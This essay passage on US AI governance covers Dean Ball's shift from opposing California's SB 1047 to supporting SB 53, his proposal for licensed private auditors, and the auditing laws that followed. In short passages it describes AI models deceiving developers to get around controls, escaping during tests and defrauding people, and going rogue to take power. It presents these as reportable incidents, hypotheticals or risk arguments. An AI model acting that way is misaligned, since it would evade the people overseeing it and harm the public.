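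The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team under Elon Musk that the Trump administration sent into federal agencies in 2025, was an early test. Hammond had already thought that staying in the corridor would require a body like it, free of the political constraints that normally block reform. In June 2025 he still thought so, though he called the results "a huge mixed bag". He said the team was using information technology to re-establish the president's control over the bureaucracy, and was also making useful repairs that few people reported. At the Department of Health and Human Services, for instance, a friend of his was trying to help staff share files between offices that used different systems. Hammond wants such basic infrastructure in place before the arrival of AI agents that could replace hundreds of thousands of federal employees.

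The benefits of that change are hard to separate from its dangers. A file system that lets officials work together also lets whoever controls the department search everything at once. Any one of hundreds of thousands of employees might refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it. Bullock and colleagues touch on this when they doubt that AI agents can reproduce the loyalties of human officials. Removing both the technical obstacles and the employees would eliminate two of the checks that have kept a large state tolerable, before any of the new safeguards exist.

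In Hyperdimensional's *AGI and Political Unrest*, Dean Ball agrees that AGI is probably close and expects a turbulent decade, but he thinks regulating AI this early could worsen the federal government's problems of legitimacy and competence. He wants governments to start by fixing basics that are in poor shape, such as public safety, budgets and the energy supply. This is safer than rebuilding the bureaucracy around AI, but it doesn't address the problem of the engineers in Solano County.

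Some of Hammond's proposals are much more open to the objection than others. An office that tests the models of a few AI laboratories is hardly open to it, since it learns nothing about ordinary citizens. Defences of the lead-lined kind are even less open to it. A federal bureaucracy staffed by AI agents with shared access to everyone's records is the proposal that most needs the constrained Leviathan Hammond had in mind in 2023. At the start of Part III, he left that vision for a fourth essay.

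## Why Dean Ball opposed California's SB 1047 and supported SB 53

Supervising a handful of AI laboratories, as Hammond wants, requires a law that specifies which laboratories it covers and what they must do. California's legislature has passed two such bills, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener, that deal with catastrophes the most powerful AI models might cause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Dean Ball was one of the earliest critics of SB 1047, but he supported SB 53.

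### What SB 1047 would have required

Ball read SB 1047 when Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* quotes much of the original text. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and any other model that could be expected to perform as well. Before training one, a developer had to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that it would have a hazardous capability, and certify this under penalty of perjury. A model had a hazardous capability if it could help someone kill many people with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, help someone do $500 million of damage by hacking critical infrastructure, or do that much damage by committing crimes on its own.

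A developer who could not certify a model had to protect it from theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and follow guidance from several official and expert bodies. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not begin training. A new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department would oversee the system and charge developers fees to pay for it. The system came close to licensing because it could prohibit a developer from training a model, although no official had to approve one.

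According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the co-sponsors of SB 1047 included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth group. Google, Meta, OpenAI and many industry associations opposed it (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, sent Wiener a list of proposed changes, and he adopted many.

The version that reached Newsom was much milder. It dropped the perjury clause and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, plus some expensive adaptations of them. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. They also had to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents. A nine-member board replaced the Frontier Model Division. The bill also protected whistleblowers,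 required data centres to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and started work on a public computing cluster.

### Ball's objections

Ball thought SB 1047 blamed a model for what somebody might do with it. Attacks on power stations are already crimes, and governments already spend a great deal on preventing them. In an email that Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution in April as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), Ball argued that it is very hard to guarantee that nobody will misuse a general-purpose tool. He pointed out that Apple can't promise that nobody will commit a crime with a MacBook it hasn't built yet. He had also tested GPT-4 with a prompt in broken English, which GPT-4 itself had written for him. In the prompt, he claimed to be the IT director of a wastewater plant who needed every employee to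 reset a password. The model wrote a polished email that a hacker could have used by adding a malicious link, and it had no way to detect the fraud.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bill counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model, and people often write phishing emails without AI. Ball's objection to the timing was stronger, because developers can roughly predict a model's benchmark scores before they train it, but not every skill it will learn. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, also objected in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would have to vouch for a model before they had tested it.

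Wiener's amendments dealt with much of this, but Ball still disliked the liability rules. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then fine-tune the model (train it further for a new purpose), which can also remove its safety features. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* objects that the original developer would have had to take reasonable care even over versions made by strangers. The bill's definition of one critical harm included giving precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and Ball believed users could trick nearly any model of the time into doing that. He had read Anthropic's letter as a proposal to let the quality of a company's safety plan largely settle whether it was liable, but in the final bill the plan was only one of many things a jury could consider.

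Ball feared that this would amount to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it has been. He asked readers to imagine a similar bill in 1984, when Apple launched the Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. He was sure computing would be worse today if it had passed. The comparison is unfair to the amended text, which required only reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. But juries usually judge reasonable care against an industry's established practices, and frontier AI had hardly any, so a cautious company might well have decided not to publish its models' weights.

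He also expected the new board to do its job badly, for reasons familiar from public choice economics. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and public employees, who all have influence in Sacramento, and Ball thought they would pressure whoever wrote the board's guidelines. The guidelines would become rules in practice even if they had no legal force. The board needed experts on nuclear and biological weapons, which suggested to him that the whole task belonged to the federal government. Developers who had tested their models with federal agencies might have had to give California classified information.

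These complaints rested on a disagreement about evidence. Ball wrote that policy should respond to known facts, and that a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was some evidence but not nearly enough. He conceded, however, that if AI were already so dangerous that releasing it without mandatory testing was wildly irresponsible, the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with it. He didn't think AI was that dangerous yet, and promised to change his mind if new evidence appeared, so he did not oppose safety mandates on principle.

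### Models, uses and companies

Newsom vetoed the bill for different reasons from Ball's. He complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, and he wanted a future bill to cover AI that makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data in high-risk settings (Fortune, 2024). Ball called the veto wise in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the next day, but he spent most of the essay warning against Newsom's alternative. He argued that the definition of "high stakes" tends to expand until it includes almost everything valuable, just as the official definition of critical infrastructure has come to include casinos and ballparks. Companies bidding for Californian government contracts already had to document every use of generative AI.

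Ball accepts laws against harmful acts, whatever tools people use, but he considers paperwork for ordinary uses of AI at least as bad as rules for models. He therefore does not simply want government to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or every business that adopts the technology.

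Hammond had already made part of this argument. In his ninety-five theses, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he says that regulating AI by use sounds friendlier to markets but often covers much more, citing the European Union's AI Act as an example. He calls compute thresholds for safety tests and disclosures "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets", at least as a temporary measure. Ball, however, expects such thresholds to work less well over time. Hammond also denies that testing and disclosure duties for training runs above $100 million would keep competitors out, because the computing power costs so much more than the paperwork. The amended SB 1047 used the same figure.

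Judging by his theses alone, Hammond favoured the kind of oversight that SB 1047 attempted but wanted it to come from Washington. He never mentions the bill in them or says whether a developer should be liable for misuse, so they don't show that he supported it. He calls comprehensive AI statutes unwise while the technology is changing so fast, and tells the states to modernize their own agencies and avoid "an incompatible patchwork of AI safety regulations". The disclosure rule he praises by name was a federal one, which the Biden administration had imposed under the Defense Production Act. Chamber of Progress quoted Hammond's employer against SB 1047, but the institute's view was not necessarily his. He and Ball discussed the veto four days afterwards on a podcast, The Dynamist's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024).

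### The article with Daniel Kokotajlo

The day after the veto, Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller bills, on audits, whistleblowers or transparency. Two weeks later he published TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI. Kokotajlo was later the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which one of the two endings has AI wipe out humanity. He and Ball still disagreed about SB 1047. Their text, which the Foundation for American Innovation also posted, offers four measures that could be either laws or voluntary commitments:

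- **Capabilities in development.** When a laboratory first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one, it tells the public. It need not reveal how it got there, and the federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- **Training goals.** Companies publish the document that describes how their models are meant to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's model spec.
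- **Safety cases.** Companies publish their reasons for believing that a model will follow its intended goals, or at least that it won't cause a catastrophe. They may redact trade secrets, and no regulator has to approve the document.
- **Whistleblower protection.** The law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks, with the final text of SB 1047 as the starting point.

Ball could accept these measures because none of them gives officials the power to stop anything. They also address his fear of concentrated power. The article warns that a company could build a system capable of changing the world almost entirely in secret, known only to its staff and perhaps a few senior officials, and calls this inconsistent with a republican form of government. For Kokotajlo, the measures would make it harder for a company to race ahead unobserved. If a company publishes its goals for a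 model, outsiders can also see when the model's behaviour is unintended, and alignment researchers can study those cases. A company may also discover that it can't explain why its model is safe when it has to write down its reasons.

The two men also agreed that they did not know how fast AI would improve. A duty to disclose is easier to agree on because it takes little from someone who expects AI to matter about as much as the word processor and gives a warning to someone who expects a new species. But agreeing on disclosure also meant that the article did not have to settle what government should do after a warning.

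### What SB 53 requires

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), which resulted, favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 on its recommendations. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called the bill "watered-down" and described it as designed to carry out independent advice without alarming the industry.

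SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The revenue test moves the law towards Ball's company-based approach, though the law keeps the compute threshold he had tried to remove.

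Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company must explain how it tests for catastrophic risk, what level of capability triggers stronger safeguards, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A company may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

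Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are not made public.

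Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Surprisingly, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company could lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service and not have to report it under that heading. By contrast, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and so shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company must report it even if nobody is hurt.

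SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers, so SB 53's protections are weaker than the ones Ball and Kokotajlo had recommended as a model. Only the state attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation, against a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, misleads the public about its risks or breaks its own framework.

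| Duty | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models using over 10^26 calculations and costing over $100 million, and of some large fine-tunes | Developers of models using over 10^26 calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it; give the attorney general an unredacted version | Write, follow and publish it |
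| Preventing harm | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No general duty beyond the company's own framework |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut a model down fully | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; disclose the use of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical risks |
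| Data centres | Identify large customers | None |
| New regulator | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent for repeat violations, where there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

The rows on harm and audits contain most of what Ball objected to. SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable and penalizes it mainly for hiding or ignoring that decision. Of the four measures in the *Time* article, SB 53 clearly adopts whistleblower protection and partly adopts the safety case. It doesn't require companies to publish their models' training goals or to announce a new capability when it first appears in the lab.

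### What changed Ball's mind

Ball explained his change of position to Robert Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview. By the end he opposed SB 1047 only moderately, because he thought the last amendments seemed productive. Within about a month of those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before answering. After using o1 a little, Ball concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was well within sight. Dangers that had seemed speculative to him now looked fairly close. In retrospect, he thinks he was slightly too optimistic about the method behind these models, but not about the direction.

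This fits his promise to update on new evidence, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and on 30 September Ball still called the veto wise because he thought SB 1047 tried to do too many things at once. He told Wiblin that conversations with SB 1047's supporters had mattered too. SB 53 was also a much smaller bill. The new models made him willing to accept some law about catastrophic risk, but not SB 1047's liability rules.

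He also argued that the delay did little harm, because no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. This is weak evidence, because the bill was aimed at rare disasters and almost everyone would have predicted a year without one, with or without the bill. A better argument for the delay is that SB 53 was far less contested, and a law that both sides accept is more likely to last.

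### How dangerous Ball thinks AI is

Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". He means a general system that is robustly better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and he expects one within five to ten years, or a little longer. He doubts that its power would be unlimited, because some problems require experiments and access to the physical world, and machinery takes years to replace. The American navy, for example, has submarines that it won't retire until the 2050s.

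In *2023*, a 2026 essay about his earlier thinking, Ball treats AI as a general-purpose technology like writing, and probably a more important one than most. He thinks many people in AI safety reason in a circle, assuming that a superintelligence can do something because it is a superintelligence. He rejects the idea that a single model could, merely by existing, transform the world too quickly for people to influence the result. This explains much of his politics, because people will have time to watch and respond if danger arrives as a technology spreads, whereas a report published on release day may be too late if the danger arrives with one model.

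Ball thinks there is a low but nonzero chance that an AI will go rogue and make itself an enemy of humanity. He argues that the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses, because war is expensive and leaves everyone poorer, while trade makes both sides richer. An AI that wanted power would therefore have an incentive to create enormous economic value rather than fight. He says this holds even if nobody really solves alignment.

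Trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Ball himself describes a future in which national income soars but AI does nearly all the mental work. A few people own the AI companies, some others collect rents from legal privileges such as the right to appear in court, and most are left with care work, religion or sex work. He compares this to the invention of farming, which on one disputed reading of the evidence made people shorter and less healthy for a very long time while landowners prospered. An AI would have much less reason to bargain in such a world, so Ball's gloomiest forecast undermines his best argument against a violent takeover.

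Ball mainly fears that people will gradually lose control over the direction of society, which puts him closer to Hammond than to Kokotajlo. He thinks AI may become something like "the market", a force that everyone has to take into account but no one controls. He also takes deliberate misuse seriously. He says that holding a terrorist legally liable for a pandemic is no comfort, so AI companies have some responsibility to prevent well-known dangers.

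Despite these fears, Ball wants less regulation, at least for now, because early rules are hard to undo. He entered the field to defend open models, which he saw as protection against a few companies becoming too powerful. A law passed to prevent one disaster could destroy that protection. But he admits that open models may be terrible and thinks it is too early to know.

He gave Wiblin another example. Future AI systems will probably be able to learn new skills while they work. They might do this by keeping an enormous amount of text in view, which would not change much about how to govern them, or by rewriting their own weights, which would create different risks. Ball prefers measures that would be useful in either case. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would be useful in both. Disclosure mostly would be too, although a report written at release would soon go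 out of date if the model kept changing itself.

Wiblin objected that a government that waits until it can see the problem may act too late, and that it could instead pass rules early and improve them each year. Ball answered that democratic government is supposed to react to what the public wants, and that a forecast he holds with 60 or 70 percent confidence is good enough for his investments but not for a law that binds everybody. He allows exceptions for well-defined problems, such as encryption that quantum computers will be able to break, which governments are already replacing.

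But waiting also depends on a forecast that a clear warning will come early enough to act on. SB 53 shows how long acting can take. It was a modest bill with little opposition, yet it took effect more than fifteen months after the release of o1-preview.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Critics of transparency laws say that disclosing a danger doesn't prevent it. A company can describe a risk accurately, decide to accept it and release the model, and under SB 53 nobody can stop it on that ground alone. The company also writes the standard by which the state will judge it, which gives it a reason to be vague, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports a further concern, that companies won't have safeguards ready before dangerous models arrive. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety work of AI laboratories,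 pointed out that Anthropic expected very powerful AI by 2026 but had no plan for reaching the security it would need.

Supporters reply that people disagree about catastrophic risk partly because so little information is public. Anthropic, which has proposed its own transparency law, says disclosure would give policymakers the evidence to decide whether more regulation is justified. Ball's objection to SB 1047 was that the evidence was thin, but AI companies hold most of the relevant evidence. Without a duty to disclose it, sceptics who want proof before regulating depend on the industry to supply it, which is the best reason for them to support a law like SB 53.

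Disclosure can also change behaviour directly. Once a safety plan is public, journalists can compare it with a competitor's, and employees can point to it when a manager wants to skip a test. Courts may treat the plan as evidence of what a careful company does, which would gradually create the standards that Ball found missing in 2024. These effects are stronger when outsiders can check the company's claims, which is why Ball has also proposed private auditors. None of them helps much if a catastrophe happens without any serious warning beforehand.

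SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the frameworks are its most visible result so far. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025. The first public dispute came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

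Both sides of the argument about transparency can cite this case. OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence and was the first to interpret it, as the critics would have predicted. But the Midas Project could allege a legal violation only because OpenAI had to follow its published framework. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the fine, so the attorney general decides whether to test OpenAI's reading in court.

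The incident reports are much harder to judge. California exempts them from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027. For the law's first year, voters and outside researchers have no official count of the incidents companies have reported.

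## Dean Ball's plan for private auditors, and the laws that followed

SB 53 makes large AI companies publish safety frameworks, but it doesn't require an outsider to check that they follow them. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that government license private auditors who could do the checking. A developer that submitted to one would gain protection from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. Later bills called such an auditor an independent verification organization (IVO). One of Ball's employers when he wrote the paper was Fathom, a policy organization that sponsored the first major bill to try the idea.

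Ball wanted only "a modicum of order" among the few companies that run into each new danger first, and did not think anyone could control all AI development. He expected any new capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so many other people would soon have whatever those companies had just built. He also thought punishing bad users wasn't enough. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to chase every one of them, while the developer would have little duty to prevent the next 10,000.

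### Why Ball rejected a central regulator

Ball had used public choice economics to argue against SB 1047's proposed board, and he now used it to argue against any single AI regulator. He was again more worried about the influence of professions and industries that AI threatens than about capture by AI companies. He took the second risk seriously, since officials tend to defer to companies that know far more than they do, but he pointed out that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. A single agency with power over every frontier model would give all the threatened groups one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. As an example of such a rule, he cited a Nevada bill requiring a licensed professional to review AI output that competes with the profession's work. He said these groups have a right to defend their interests, but that elected legislators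 should settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a technical agency.

Ball also doubted that government could supervise AI well. Doing so will probably require using AI, and agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Congress may also underfund an agency whose mission it supports. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had support from both parties, yet the bureau had outdated computers and too little money, and in early 2025 it faced a possible budget cut. Companies also need to share what they learn about safety, but sharing it directly may break antitrust law, and they may not trust a government intermediary that could use the information against them.

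By most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had managed to hire experts, so Ball does not claim that only government has trouble doing so. This weakens his case somewhat, because an agency with able staff but too little money needs a bigger budget, and a private body is only one way to find the money.

Without a regulator, the default is tort law, which lets people sue over injuries and damaged property. Ball wanted to keep it for a developer's own failures. If an OpenAI model escaped during a test and defrauded people, he thought the victims should be able to sue OpenAI. He still objected to making developers liable for their customers' misuse, and now compared AI to platforms such as electricity and the telephone network. The victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also imagined a world of apes in which someone finds and sells spring water that gives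 the drinker human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything the drinkers ever did with that intelligence, the business would soon fail.

The comparison leaves out how much an AI company can see. A power company doesn't know what its customers do with their electricity, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can read requests and refuse some of them. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the precautions he wants. A developer that can prevent some misuse should meet some standard of care, though it is harder to decide who should set it.

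Ball's complaints about courts are more persuasive on that question. Judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards, in whatever order the cases reached them. Victims receive only about half of the money courts award in tort cases, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. People also tend to sue whoever is richest. Ball mentions Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on Anthropic's models. If a business had hurt someone by using Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whether or not it was to blame.

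### How the bargain works

Under Ball's plan, a legislature sets up a commission. In the federal version, its members include the heads of agencies with some knowledge of AI, such as the AI Safety Institute, and people appointed by Congress and the president. The commission licenses IVOs that can show technical and legal skill and independence from the industry, and Ball wants it to license several. He gives it no broad power to make rules, to keep officials from widening their mission.

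Each IVO publishes its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer can choose an IVO, or it can stay out of the system and remain open to tort lawsuits. Each IVO audits its developers every year and certifies those that meet its standards. While the certificate lasts, the developer has a safe harbour, meaning that nobody can successfully sue it in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. Civil rights, consumer protection and environmental laws still apply, as does tort law if the developer is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its own use of a model causes the harm.

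The IVO can withdraw the safe harbour from a developer that breaks the standards. The commission audits the IVOs and renews their licences periodically. If an IVO is negligent, for instance by ignoring a developer's violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses the safe harbour.

Ball took much of this from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. As he points out, Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the plan would cover. Ball hoped that competition would keep costs down and lead IVOs to try new methods, such as AI agents that write tests or monitor a company continuously. One IVO might specialize in open models and another in startups. The plan resembles Hammond's story about Uber, in which ratings and software did the taxi commission's work. However, the commission in Ball's plan can put a private regulator out of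 business.

### What a developer would pay and save

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to join. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Invented figure, for one year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of certification, including fees, extra tests and staff time | $30 million |
| Chance of losing a large lawsuit over customers' misuse | 2 percent |
| Damages if the developer loses | $2 billion |
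| Expected damages (2 percent of $2 billion) | $40 million |
| Legal fees | $10 million |
| Total expected liability | $50 million |
| Share of that liability that certification removes | 90 percent |

The other 10 percent allows for cases in which the protection fails, because the developer was grossly negligent or its IVO lost its licence. Certification saves the developer $45 million and costs $30 million, so it joins and comes out $15 million ahead. More generally, if L is the expected liability, s the share that certification removes and C the cost of certification, a developer that cares only about money joins when

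s × L > C

Small changes can reverse the developer's decision. If the chance of losing a large lawsuit is 1 percent, the expected liability falls to $30 million. Certification then saves only $27 million, less than its $30 million cost, so the developer stays out. It also stays out if the legislature offers too little protection. Ball considers a weaker version with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. If this removed half of the original liability, it would save $25 million, which is also less than the cost. Ball accepts that some companies might decline certification on these terms. Another version keeps the full safe harbour only for smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in damage.

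In the largest disasters, a company has no financial reason to take into account the harm it couldn't pay for. If a company is worth $50 billion and its model helps someone do $500 billion of damage, the company can't pay for nine-tenths of it. Relying on lawsuits has this weakness as much as Ball's plan does, which is a reason to have someone check the company beforehand.

### How competition could lower standards

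Now suppose a second, more lenient IVO requires fewer tests, so certification costs only $10 million. Both certificates give the same legal protection, so the lenient one leaves the developer $35 million ahead instead of $15 million. Other developers have the same reason to choose it, and the strict IVO has to relax its tests or lose its clients.

Ball saw this danger, so he made the developers share the punishment. In his example, Companies A and B both go to the most lenient IVO. When B's model causes a major harm, the commission revokes the IVO's licence, and both companies lose their protection. A therefore has a reason to avoid an IVO that accepts careless clients.

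However, the threat has to be very credible to work. With the invented figures, the lenient IVO is the better buy until the developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the protection will fail when needed. At that point the lenient certificate saves an expected $25 million and costs $10 million, for the same net gain of $15 million as the strict one. Ball also doesn't specify whether revoking the IVO's licence would expose A to lawsuits over harm its customers have already caused. If revocation affects only later harm, A can move to another IVO and lose very little.

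The commission might also hesitate to revoke a large IVO's authorization, because much of the industry would lose its protection at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants it used only for serious misconduct. The main checks on IVOs would then be the commission's routine audits and the IVOs' own reputations. Ball expects corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, to value a certificate, and they have little reason to value one from an IVO that certifies everybody.

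### What happened to SB 813

California was the first state to consider the idea. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill began in 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. The replacement text was close to Ball's plan. The state attorney general would designate private bodies for three years at a time, based on their plans for handling risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape. These bodies would certify individual models and applications, whereas Ball had wanted to oversee whole companies. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the defendant could cite the model's certification at the time as a defence.

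An amendment soon weakened this defence to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, one of the alternatives Ball had considered. The appropriations committee then held the bill, according to *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, a summer 2025 essay in The Dispatch. After SB 53 became law, Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote his bill, SB 813, and dropped the presumption. The new text created a state commission, which in later drafts would write safety standards for the auditors to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven-member commission could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and all the other fields that use AI. Its letter appears in *SB 813* (2026), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The commission was also dropped, and Newsom signed the remaining bill on 9 September 2026.

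The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the job to California's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. No company has to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. If someone sues a developer that went through an audit, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury can consider it and still find the developer negligent.

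The new law therefore does not include the liability protection, which was the main reason Ball had given developers to join. If an audit under the law reduced the hypothetical developer's expected liability by a tenth, it would save the company $5 million and cost $30 million. Such a company will hire an IVO only if its customers or insurers insist, or if another law requires an audit.

### The auditor registry, Illinois and the White House accord

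A companion bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, became law on the same day. Its text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. A registered auditor may not audit its own work or a company in which it has a stake that would impair its judgment. It also may not assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking one there during the audit.

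The auditor gives the company a report that suggests repairs and describes anything the auditor could not examine. AB 1405 does not require the company to publish the report or make the repairs. The law's penalties apply to bad auditors, whom the agency can remove from the registry and refer to the attorney general. People can report misconduct on the agency's website, and an auditor's employees may do so without fear of legal retaliation.

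*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments. Illinois had already gone further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's annual audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. OpenAI and Anthropic had supported SB 315.

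Most of SB 315 resembles SB 53, and the two laws define large frontier developers in the same way. From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must know frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework and reports any material deviations. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

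A bad report does not stop a company from selling its model. But the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation. The audit makes a penalty more likely, because someone with access to internal records has already looked for violations. But the audit has the same weakness as SB 53, because a company can write an undemanding framework, follow it and get a clean report on that point. Ball's IVOs would write the standards themselves, so they could at least fail a company whose framework was too weak.

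On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary. No court can enforce it, so a bad audit finding has no legal consequence under the accord. If the companies police themselves, each presumably picks its own auditor.

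| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor checks | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan, 2025 | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The IVO's own safety and security standards | No certificate and no safe harbour |
| SB 813, first AI version, 2025 | The developer, from bodies the attorney general designates | The private body's requirements for a model or application | No certificate and no legal defence based on it |
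| SB 813, as signed in 2026 | The developer, if it wants an audit | A model's risks, or the controls needed to comply with state law | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit |
| AB 1405, 2026 | The audited company, from the registry | The controls needed to comply with state law | The company receives suggested repairs |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | The developer | Compliance with the law's framework requirements | Publication, and possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
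| White House accord, 2026 | Presumably each company | Presumably internal controls | No legal consequence |

Neither California nor Illinois has enacted Ball's bargain. California will designate auditors but dropped the reward for hiring one. Illinois requires companies to hire an auditor without giving them immunity. Ohio has an IVO bill, and Connecticut has proposed a pilot programme. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft, would license IVOs and require large developers to use them.

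### Auditors and their clients

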